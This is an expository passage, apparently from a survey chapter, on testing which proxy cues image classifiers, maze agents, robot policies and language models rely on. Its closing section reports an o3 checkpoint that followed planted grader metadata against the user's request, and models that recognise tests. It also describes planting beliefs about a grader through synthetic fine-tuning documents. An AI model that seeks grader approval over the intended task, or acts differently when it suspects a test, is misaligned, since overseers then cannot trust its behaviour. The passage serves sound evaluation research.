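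Among the two- and three-layer models with a qualifying head, 96% labelled most conflict strings by the nesting rule. Checking for such a head missed 32% of the models that labelled strings this way. Li and colleagues then tested predictions on held-out models. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

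| Information used | Held-out models with familiar settings | Held-out models with a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying attention heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings were available, knowing the settings was more useful than inspecting the model's internals. Attention helped most when the settings were new. The 0.85 is somewhat inflated because it includes one-layer models, which never had a qualifying head and never learned nesting.

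The second population was 79 six-layer models trained on the question task, which differed essentially only in their seeds. Here a head qualified if it usually put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary verb. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-verb rule, and they accounted for 85% of all the models that did, so about 53 of the 79 models (67%) mostly followed the rule. Finding the head therefore raises the estimated probability that a model mostly follows the rule only from 67% to 76%, while not finding it lowers that probability to about 40%.

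It would be natural to assume that the qualifying heads carry out the rule they predict. Li and colleagues tested this in the bracket models by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. The effect depended on the type of head:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Flattening attention in models with these heads made them follow the nesting rule less, as expected.
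- Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last bracket is one, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Flattening attention in models with these heads made them follow the nesting rule more.

Sign-matching heads were much more common than the other type. They tend to occur in models that follow the nesting rule, but they seem to work against it. Flattening one head at a time and replacing each head's attention with its average pattern both had weaker effects in the same directions. In the question models, ablating the qualifying heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

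Li and colleagues found the contrast between the two types when they classified heads by their attention on the conflict strings. When they instead used attention on training-like strings, which a forecaster would have, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. Heads can change type between the two kinds of string, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on training-like strings consistently attended to violations on the conflict strings. The evidence that a pattern can predict a rule while suppressing it is therefore weaker for the patterns a forecaster would use.

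A tester who ablated these heads only on training-like strings might have concluded that they hardly matter. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on conflict strings.

Using such a pattern as a predictor requires a population of models whose rules are already known. Building that population takes little compute for the bracket classifiers, which have at most 153,000 parameters, and is still practical for the question models, which have about 19 million each, but it takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

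### Training output heads to disagree

Ordinary training favours some solutions over others, so more seeds may only produce more copies of the favourite. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, address this with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several output heads, which are separate final layers that each give their own answer (they have nothing to do with attention heads). Every output head has to fit the labelled training data. The method also uses unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will run, and on these it pushes the heads' answers to be statistically independent. Training minimises:

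Σ_i L(f_i) + λ1 · Σ_(i≠j) I(f_i, f_j) + λ2 · Σ_i KL(p(f_i) ‖ p(y))

L(f_i) is the usual error of head i on the labelled data. I(f_i, f_j) is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how well one head's answer can be predicted from the other's and is 0 if they are independent. The last term penalises a head if the proportions of its answers differ from the expected proportions p(y). Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabelled input the same answer. λ1 and λ2 are the weights on the two penalties.

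In the wolf example, the cues c1 and c2 agree on all the labelled images. Suppose all four combinations of the cues are equally common in the unlabelled images. If both heads follow c1, one head's answer determines the other's, so their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If one head follows c1 and the other follows c2, their answers are independent, so their mutual information is 0. Penalizing mutual information therefore pushes the heads to follow different cues.

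Rewarding disagreement alone would not do this reliably, because a head could use the same cue as another head and still disagree with it completely by giving the opposite answer on every unlabelled image. The mutual information would again be 0.69, so DivDis penalises that solution too.

Lee and colleagues tried a similar example with points on a plane. The labelled points were all at the top left or bottom right, so either the horizontal or the vertical position was enough to classify them. At first, two heads learned nearly the same boundary. After about 100 steps the boundaries diverged, and one head ended up using the horizontal position and the other the vertical.

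One image test used a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every labelled waterbird had a water background and every labelled landbird a land background. On the worst combination of bird and background, ordinary training got 7.0% right, compared with 36.0% for an ensemble of two independently trained networks, with a few labels to choose the better one, and 82.4% for DivDis. On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods that used unlabelled images.

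The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the proxy was a drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. DivDis improved the ranking score for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. In another test, each input combined four small pictures, each enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best accuracy for each cue was 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for photographs of objects. Guessing would give 50%, so the method almost missed the photographs, which were the hardest cue to learn.

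### Choosing a head with a few labels

DivDis doesn't identify which head follows the target. To find out, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. If one head classifies cows and camels by the animal and the other by the background, one labelled image of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between them. On images that paired a digit with a photograph, one label was enough to pick the better head, while choosing inputs at random took up to 32 labels. On Waterbirds, DivDis with four labels did better than two other methods that used 128 labels for further training.

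Lee and colleagues also prove how many random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 · log(2N/δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads and δ = 0.05, about 35 labels are enough if the error rates differ by 0.5, but a difference of 0.1 requires nearly 900. When the error rates are that close, choosing the wrong head reduces accuracy only a little.

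A person can sometimes choose a head without new labels by looking at a map of the image regions each head uses. In the paired images, one head used the digit and the other used the photograph. The rejected heads are as useful as the chosen one for finding proxies, and the inputs on which the heads disagree can be used as conflict inputs.

### How far forced disagreement reaches

The unlabelled inputs have to include cases where the cues conflict. If c1 and c2 agree on 90% of these inputs, two heads that each correctly follow a different cue have a mutual information of about 0.37, so the loss penalises the solution the tester wants. If the cues always agree, the unlabelled data cannot separate them.

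Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this dependence in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* by comparing DivDis with D-BAT, which trains models one after another and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones. On images that paired a digit with a photograph, DivDis did best when the cues agreed on half the unlabelled inputs, and D-BAT did best when they never agreed. At other levels of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. On celebrity photographs, each method's accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between half agreement and none.

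The results also depend on the network's architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis on the fully correlated Waterbirds images with ten combinations of the two, and accuracy on the worst group ranged from 7.8% to 70.5%. Going from two heads to five made no meaningful difference, and DivDis did worse with 64.

They also prove that diversity alone doesn't guarantee that any head finds the target. If the right answers for two inputs are 1 and 1, three heads could answer 0 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 0. Any two of these heads agree on at most one input, but none gets more than half the answers right. Similarly, with 1,024 inputs, there can be 2,047 heads that each get at most half the answers right, with any two agreeing on at most half the inputs. The method works in practice because networks don't produce answers at random from all the possibilities.

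Forced disagreement can find solutions that ordinary training would miss. Lee and colleagues added noise to the horizontal position in their plane example, so that classifying by it fitted the labelled data slightly less well than classifying by vertical position. Ordinary training would favour the vertical position, but one of the DivDis heads learned to use the horizontal position. A head that finds a rule this way may be the only evidence that the network could learn it, and a deployed model may have learned nothing like it.

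Networks still learn these solutions naturally. Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on a diverse head's labels, starting from different initial weights, and measured how often the two agreed on new images. On one set of photographs, agreement was 82% for D-BAT's labels and 81% for DivDis's, compared with 83% for the true labels and 63% for random ones. The penalty seems to move the search to another rule that the network can learn easily, so a proxy found this way could plausibly appear in ordinary training if the data or settings changed.

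### From a population to one model

A population of models shows which proxies are possible and how common they are across runs, but not that any one model has learned several. Suppose 100 copies of the wolf classifier, taken together, answer "wolf" on half of all conflict inputs. Fifty might always follow c1 while the other fifty always follow c2, or every copy might follow c1 on some inputs and c2 on others. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to record each copy's answers separately.

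Even then, a copy with intermediate accuracy may not be mixing the two known rules. The first-symbol models scored about 55% on the conflict strings, which could look like a mixture of counting and nesting. Li and colleagues could rule out a mixture because the models gave nearly identical answers on individual strings, and the first symbol explained those answers.

A copy that always follows one rule may also have learned a second cue that is inactive or too weak to change the label. The best evidence that a bracket model had two strategies came from studying that model alone. The heuristic that explained its answers on conflict strings couldn't explain its accuracy on strings like those in its training data.

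A population of models gives a starting estimate of how likely the deployed model is to rely on a given proxy. If 30% of copies rely on snow, and the deployed model came from the same training procedure, there is about a 30% chance that it relies on snow too. But if 30% rely on snow and 70% on ear shape, we can't estimate from those figures how many rely on both.

Output heads from DivDis provide even less evidence about an ordinary model, because they are trained with a different objective. Lee and colleagues showed this with points that had three coordinates, each of which could predict the label. Independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of all three, while DivDis heads relied on different ones. Looking only at the heads could therefore lead someone to expect an ordinary model to use one coordinate instead of all three.

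### When retraining costs too much

Repeating only the last stage of training takes much less compute than starting again. McCoy and colleagues did this with BERT, and their 100 copies differed greatly even though all began from the same pretrained model. But if the model learned a proxy during pretraining, every copy may inherit it, and comparing the copies will then make the proxy look inevitable.

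Some developers release several copies of a model trained with different seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used such copies of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, to check a finding about how models resolve ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly in every copy, but the layer containing the most important attention heads varied. A tester looking for the same mechanism in another copy should therefore search every layer.

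Smaller models are a less reliable substitute. The bracket classifiers learned different rules depending on their depth, and the effect of the seed also changes with size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that language models with different seeds become less similar during training, and that larger ones then slowly become more similar while smaller ones never do. Experiments on small models may therefore overestimate how much large ones vary. But this similarity is an average over words, and the models converged less reliably on rare words than on common ones, so large models could still differ on unusual conflict inputs.

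A tester who can train only one model can save copies of it during training and test each copy on the same conflict inputs. If the answers keep changing while ordinary accuracy stays level, as in the unstable runs that Qin and colleagues found, this suggests that several rules are competing. Steady answers are weaker evidence that the data allow only one rule, because the model may have settled early on a rule that it would not have learned with another seed.

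Training several output heads also takes relatively little compute because they share the rest of the network. Lee and colleagues estimate that each DivDis training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one. A tester could use even less by freezing the deployed model and training only new heads on its activations. The heads would show which cues the model represents well enough to fit the labels, but, as with a probe, the model's own output might not depend on those cues.

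## Setting candidate proxies against each other

Heatmaps, generated pictures, circuits and retrained copies all suggest cues that a model might use. To find out which of these a particular model uses, and which it follows when they conflict, a tester has to build inputs on which the cues point to different answers. Changing one cue in one picture is a start, but it doesn't show how two cues combine. To show that, the tester has to cross them by making inputs with every combination of their values.

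### Crossing the cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on objects whose features pointed to different labels. Suppose small objects always belonged to class 1 in training, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3. If the model puts a small blue triangle in class 1, it relied on size. Class 2 would indicate shape, and class 3 colour.

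Scimeca and colleagues labelled every test image by one cue at a time and measured each model's accuracy against those labels. With three classes, a model that follows colour perfectly scores 100% on colour and 33.3% on every other cue. A simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer both came close to this pattern. A small ResNet also preferred colour, but less completely. The results varied little across ten initialisations. When colour no longer predicted the label, the models relied on size instead.

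Crossing works best if each cue also has a neutral value. In the wolf example, the first cue is the animal's ears and the second is the background. The tester can neutralize them by hiding the ears or replacing the background with plain grey. The table gives the "wolf" scores of four models that all fit the same training data. The last two columns describe one model, which uses the ears in close-ups and the background in distant shots.

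| Ears, background | Ears only | Adds the cues, weights (3, 1) | Background as backup | Switching, close-up | Switching, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf, wolf | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| wolf, husky | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| hidden, wolf | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| hidden, husky | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Without the last two rows, the model that keeps the background as a backup would look just like the one that uses only the ears. Testers should also record the context (close-up or distant shot), because the switching model's scores averaged over both are 4, 0, 2 and −2, the same as those of a model with weights (2, 2).

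The tester should keep the animal, pose and lighting the same within each set of crossed images, so that only the cues can explain a change in score, but vary them between sets in case the result depends on one particular husky. To test a training procedure rather than one finished model, the tester should also repeat the experiment on models trained with different seeds and keep each model's results separate.

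### When there are too many combinations

With k two-valued cues there are 2^k combinations, which is 8 for three cues and 1,024 for ten. Adding a neutral value to each cue raises the total for ten cues to 59,049. A reasonable plan for ten two-valued cues is to test the input on which they all agree, the 10 inputs with one cue flipped and the 45 with two flipped. If the cues' effects add up, the scores for single flips will predict the scores for pairs. The tester can then check a random sample of inputs with three or more flips and focus any remaining effort where the predictions fail.

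Alavi (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *Peel, Don't Whack* by adding four cues to photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Predictions based on how much flipping each cue alone changed an image's score explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on images with several cues flipped. However, planted cues are easy to vary independently, and natural cues may interact more.

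Recording scores as well as labels matters even more when there are many cues. With eight planted cues, changing one rarely changed the label, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted label changes found no cues in three of five training runs, while one that measured the change in score found all eight.

### Varying the strength of a cue

A crossed test normally sets each cue to full strength, which can hide a weaker proxy. Take the model with weights (3, 1), and let the ears indicate "wolf" at strength 1 while the background indicates "husky" at strength s. The score is 3 − s:

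| Strength of the background cue | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | wolf |
| 2 | 1 | wolf |
| 3 | 0 | tie |
| 4 | −1 | husky |

The label changes only when the background cue is more than three times as strong as the ear cue, so a test that checks only the label when both cues are equally strong would miss the background's influence.

If the tester can't make the background three times as snowy, they can weaken the ears instead, for instance by blurring them. With the background at strength 1 and the ears at strength t, the score is 3t − 1, so the label changes when t falls below 1/3.

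The scores as s increases show how the model combines the cues. If the model adds them, its score falls steadily through zero. A model that follows only the stronger of the two weighted cues would also change its label at s = 3, but its score would stay at 3 until then and drop suddenly to −3. It helps to plot each image separately, because if images switch at different strengths, their average will look gradual even when every switch is sudden.

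The scale for a cue's strength also has to reflect the cue's effect on the model. Doubling the contrast of a watermark doesn't necessarily double its effect, so if the model switches cues when one is "three times the strength" of the other, that ratio depends on the tester's scale as well as the model's weights. The ranking of the cues can also change with the range of strengths tested. The most useful range to test is the one expected in deployment.

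### Colour and shape in maze agents

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It generally went to the gem, which suggests that it had learned to seek colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the choice had been unequal because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference.

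They then replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents preferred the line. The way computers store colour can explain this, though a preference for yellow over other colours can't. Each picture consists of a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that detects its goal through the green channel can't detect a red line on a black background, so it will go to the yellow gem even if it prefers lines. The outcome of the apparent contest between colour and shape therefore depended largely on which channel each agent happened to use.

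Reliance on the green channel doesn't fully explain the agents' preferences. In agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference for a green line over a red one explained only 56% of the variation in the preference for a yellow gem over a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, which reliance on the green channel would not produce. Some strategies are also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

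Brown and Young (2026) tested preferences more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then trained some of the agents on a second goal. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these agents, so the earlier result doesn't reflect a general preference for colour. Agents trained on a second goal also kept some preference for features of the first.

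To check whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

If object A scores 2 and object B scores 1, an agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. A tester with many candidate goals could therefore skip some comparisons and look more closely at any pair where the prediction fails.

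Brown and Young also recorded how often an agent reached neither object. Without that count, an agent that chose A in 80 mazes and B in 20 would look the same as one that chose A in 8, B in 2 and reached neither in the other 90. An agent may also earn low reward on the intended goal only because it is lost, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well their agents did on the proxy goal too. In one of their games, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake.

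### The detour test

A choice between two objects shows which one an agent prefers, but the agent may also want the loser. The detour test measures this by making the preferred object more expensive to reach. Suppose an agent acts as if a gem is worth 10, a line is worth 7 and each step costs 0.5. It will choose the gem if:

10 − 0.5 · (steps to the gem) > 7 − 0.5 · (steps to the line)

The agent will walk up to six extra steps for the gem, and beyond that it will take the line. An agent that doesn't value the line will go to the gem until the gem is no longer worth the walk, and even then it won't turn to the line. The distance at which an agent switches from the gem to the line is like the switching strength in a graded test.

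The tester should vary the positions of both objects, since an agent might have learned to go to the right-hand side of the maze. Reaching either object should end the episode, or the agent may collect both. The agent should also have been penalized for extra steps in training, since otherwise it might wander. Brown and Young's agents lost 0.1 points for each step.

Agents can also pick up objects by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by pairing the yellow line with an invisible object, which their agents stepped on about 20% of the time on the way to the line. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. A second control is a visible object with an unfamiliar colour and shape. If the agent makes the same detours for this object as for the line, it may be drawn to any object, and the detours don't show what it learned from the line.

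Brown and Young's results are averages over many maze layouts, so they don't show how far an agent would walk for its second choice. Grouping the same episodes by the difference in distance would be an easy way to find out.

### Texture against shape

The best-known conflict test is by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

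The preference depended on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. That model's share of shape answers was 81%.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with the test. The "texture" also included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

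Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

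The cue strengths in this comparison are also unequal. Burgert and colleagues found that their smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while their 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The network may have performed better with texture suppressed than with shape suppressed partly because less of the texture was removed. The researchers also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and these may contain several strong cues, any of which would be enough to classify the image.

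The two experiments also measure different things. Suppose a network gives texture a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 2. It follows texture whenever the two cues conflict at equal strength, but it can still get the right answer from shape when texture is removed. The network would therefore seem biased towards texture in the first experiment and hardly dependent on it in the second. Burgert and colleagues make a strong case against the original images, but keeping 80% of accuracy without texture doesn't show that a network would favour shape when both cues are equally strong.

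*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with reporting only the ratio of shape to texture answers. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%. The ratio also depends on which answers the tester allows. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, average accuracy on the conflict images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when the networks could choose any ImageNet label, and 20% and 30% when they could choose only from the test's own categories. From these averages, shape's share of the recognised cues would rise from 16% to 40%.

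Many of the images were also hard for people to recognise. Kim and colleagues found that participants' agreement was 0.73 on the shapes and only 0.29 on the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. They made a replacement set with clearer cues, on which agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, and they score sensitivity to each cue separately. Checks like these should come before any conflict test, because if a model can't recognise a cue on its own, the fact that it follows another cue reveals little about its preference between them.

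### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests two shortcuts separately and together, using a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image shows a city or country type of car, on a city or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the car 95% of the time. A ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy on similar images. Accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were.

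The last drop is far larger than the other two combined, which can happen even when the cues don't interact. Suppose the car adds 2 to the score for the right answer, the background adds or subtracts 3, and the object adds or subtracts 2.5. If only the background misleads, the score is 1.5, and if only the object misleads, it is 2.5, so the model is right both times. If both mislead, the score is −3.5 and the model is wrong.

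Li and colleagues then tried existing methods for removing shortcuts. When a method was given information about only one of the two shortcuts, it usually made the other worse. One method, which gives extra weight to the groups of images with the most errors, reduced the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background from 14.6 points to 4.2, but increased the drop caused by a misleading object from 11.3 to 26.9. Another method, which balances the groups by discarding images, eliminated the drop for objects but increased the drop for backgrounds from 15.4 to 60.2.

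Li and colleagues interpret this as stronger reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi shows that the same pattern can appear without stronger reliance. In the example above, a car with a misleading object scores 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5. If an engineer removes the model's use of the background, the score falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong. Its weight on the object hasn't changed, but the background no longer helps offset it. The worst-case score still improves, from −3.5 to −0.5.

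Alavi found this trade-off in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training a network to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised its accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Li and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show how much of their effect comes from lost support and how much from a heavier weight on the remaining cue. Measuring how much the score changes when only the object changes, before and after the repair, would separate the two contributions.

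The safest approach is to correct for all the known shortcuts together and retest every combination. Li and colleagues did this by training a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combining the layers' outputs. The three drops shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

### Measuring the conflict inside a robot policy

Running a robot through every combination is slow, so it would help to predict its choice from its internal state. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tried this with models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained the models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, so a model could tell the tasks apart without using the instruction. Then they paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint.

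When the viewpoints differed most, the model π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of these episodes. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, but it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time, compared with 62% on the original pairings, so avoiding the shortcut did not mean it could follow the instruction.

To measure the conflict internally, Gerigk and colleagues average the activations from which the model produces its movements, once for each original pairing. For a crossed input, one of these averages shares the instruction and the other shares the viewpoint. If h is the model's state on the crossed input, the "action margin" is:

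m = (distance from h to the instruction's average − distance from h to the viewpoint's average) / (distance between the two averages)

If these distances are 3, 1 and 4, the margin is 0.5, and a positive value means the state is closer to the one for the viewpoint. The calculation needs only the first camera images, so the robot doesn't have to move. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, ranking shortcut use by the margin gave nearly the same order as ranking it by the models' behaviour (rank correlation 0.83).

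Gerigk and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to the image or the instruction at individual layers. In early layers, the image pushed the model's internal state towards the task associated with the viewpoint. In later layers, the instruction could shift it back, strongly in SmolVLA and weakly or not at all in the models that used the shortcut. The outcome depended on how well the later layers corrected the earlier ones.

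The margin compares only two actions, so a state that leads to a third action still gets a value. The correlation also describes differences between models and doesn't establish that the margin can predict a single episode. The margin is best used for choosing which combinations to run on the robot.

In an experiment with a real robot, adding a second cue made one SmolVLA variant much more likely to follow the cues instead of the instruction. When only the colour of a cup matched the task in training, the variant followed the colour in 17.5% of crossed trials, where the colour conflicted with the instruction. When a blue towel in the background also matched the task in training, the variant followed the cues in every crossed trial. These trials set the cup and towel together against the instruction, so they don't show whether the towel was enough by itself. Trials that set the cup against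 the towel would show this.

### Unnatural inputs and unlisted cues

Crossed inputs are unusual by design, and a model may react to the editing instead of the cue. For example, a husky pasted onto any new background has odd edges. The best control is the same kind of edit without the change in meaning, such as replacing one snowy background with another. Alavi's automated search for shortcuts wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 meaningless edits when it compared each one with minor changes such as flipping or cropping the image, but none when it compared them with edits of the same kind.

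An edit can also fail to change the cue. When Alavi used an image generator to replace backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the background to the other type. A tester who didn't look at the pictures would underestimate how much the model uses the background. A language model may also recognise a contrived prompt as a test, which the next section discusses.

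A crossed design tests only the cues that the tester lists. Langosco and colleagues, for example, compared colour with shape but hadn't listed the colour channel. A test that crossed only shape, texture and background would also miss a cue that Li and colleagues found in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points.

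The results sometimes suggest that a cue is missing from the list. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces whose age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks were right on every training-like face, but no single cue accounted for their answers on mixed faces, and the researchers suggest that an unlisted cue was involved. The results don't quite establish this, because a network that took a majority vote of the three cues would also get every training-like face right and would score only 75% on each cue. A network that gave different answers to faces with the same age group, gender and ethnicity would be better evidence, but the tester would still have to rule out differences in strength, such as one face looking older than another in the same age group.

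*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that passing tests for known shortcuts doesn't show that a model uses the right features, and that removing those shortcuts can lead the model to rely on unknown ones. So a tester should repeat the search for candidates after each repair, preferably on inputs where all the known cues are neutral. If the model still answers confidently on those inputs, where only the target should be left to guide it, the tester can look for other features they share.

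## Testing competing motives in models that may recognise a test

A husky pasted onto snow can mislead an image classifier, but the classifier can't work out that someone is testing it. A capable language model sometimes can, and its answer may then depend on what it infers about the tester. This is a particular problem for one proxy, the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. (A "belief" here is information that the model answers and acts on as if it were true.)

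Their example comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They asked a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

The grader usually rewards what the developers intend, so a reward-seeking model usually behaves just like one that follows their intentions. Adding training examples that separate the proxy from the target worked for CoinRun, but it works poorly here because the grader also scores those examples. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward still earns full reward on them.

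A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking. The CoinRun agent earned plenty of reward by going right, and nothing suggests that it represented a grader. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A model could disable difficult tests from a learned habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

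### Stating the conflict in the prompt

The easiest test is to describe the conflict in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues used a note added to short Python problems to tell the model that the grader preferred one coding style and that another authority, either users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed. When they instructed a model to favour one authority, the test correctly identified which one.

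Without such instructions, the results were less stable. With the note in the user's message, the later model GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in the two comparisons. With an added one-line label hinting at a hidden purpose, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In some of its reasoning, GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference as a possible trap.

The prompt test also didn't consistently show a late o3 checkpoint following the grader more than an early one. Højmark and colleagues count this as a failure of the test, partly because they expected reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking and their other method found an increase. This is somewhat circular, since they have to assume the other method is right. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its motives. The reversal in GPT-5.5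 is better evidence against the prompt test, because the added label didn't mention the grader.

### Training in opposite beliefs

Their other method, synthetic document fine-tuning, changes the model's beliefs before the test by training it further on invented articles, memos and papers that treat some claim as true. The test prompt then contains no conflict for the model to notice. Fine-tuning also helps with claims that a model would probably disbelieve if they appeared in a prompt, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks.

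The procedure is:

1. Choose two mutually exclusive options that don't affect whether the answer is right. One of the three choices Højmark and colleagues used was whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. The others were single or double quotation marks, and whether the code catches errors or stops when they occur.
2. Describe a world in which the grader rewards one option and OpenAI's leadership prefers the other. Have a language model turn the description into documents, about 4,600 for each authority.
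3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and record how often each uses the first option.
5. Subtract one rate from the other.

If *f* is using a comprehension, the result is:

gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the leadership prefers loops − rate of *f* when the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers *f*

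If the rates are 80% and 30%, the model favours the grader by 50 percentage points. The documents describe only what each authority rewards. They leave out how AI models respond, because a model could otherwise imitate the behaviour it read about.

An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one authority at a time. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents describing a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions. Giving the authorities opposite preferences blocks this inference.

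A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Moving from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does moving from 90% to about 96%.

The log-odds gap is easy to interpret if the model adds its influences together. Let w_G be the weight it gives the grader, w_D the weight it gives the developer, and b its ordinary tendency to use comprehensions. The log-odds are b + w_G − w_D in one copy and b − w_G + w_D in the other, so the gap is 2(w_G − w_D). b cancels, but the gap measures only how much more the model relies on the grader than on the developer. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give a gap of 2, as do weights of 1 and 0. Comparing the grader with an authority the model ignores would distinguish these cases, giving gaps of 3 and 2. Højmark and colleagues included the fictional European law as a control of roughly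 this kind.

### Models with known aims

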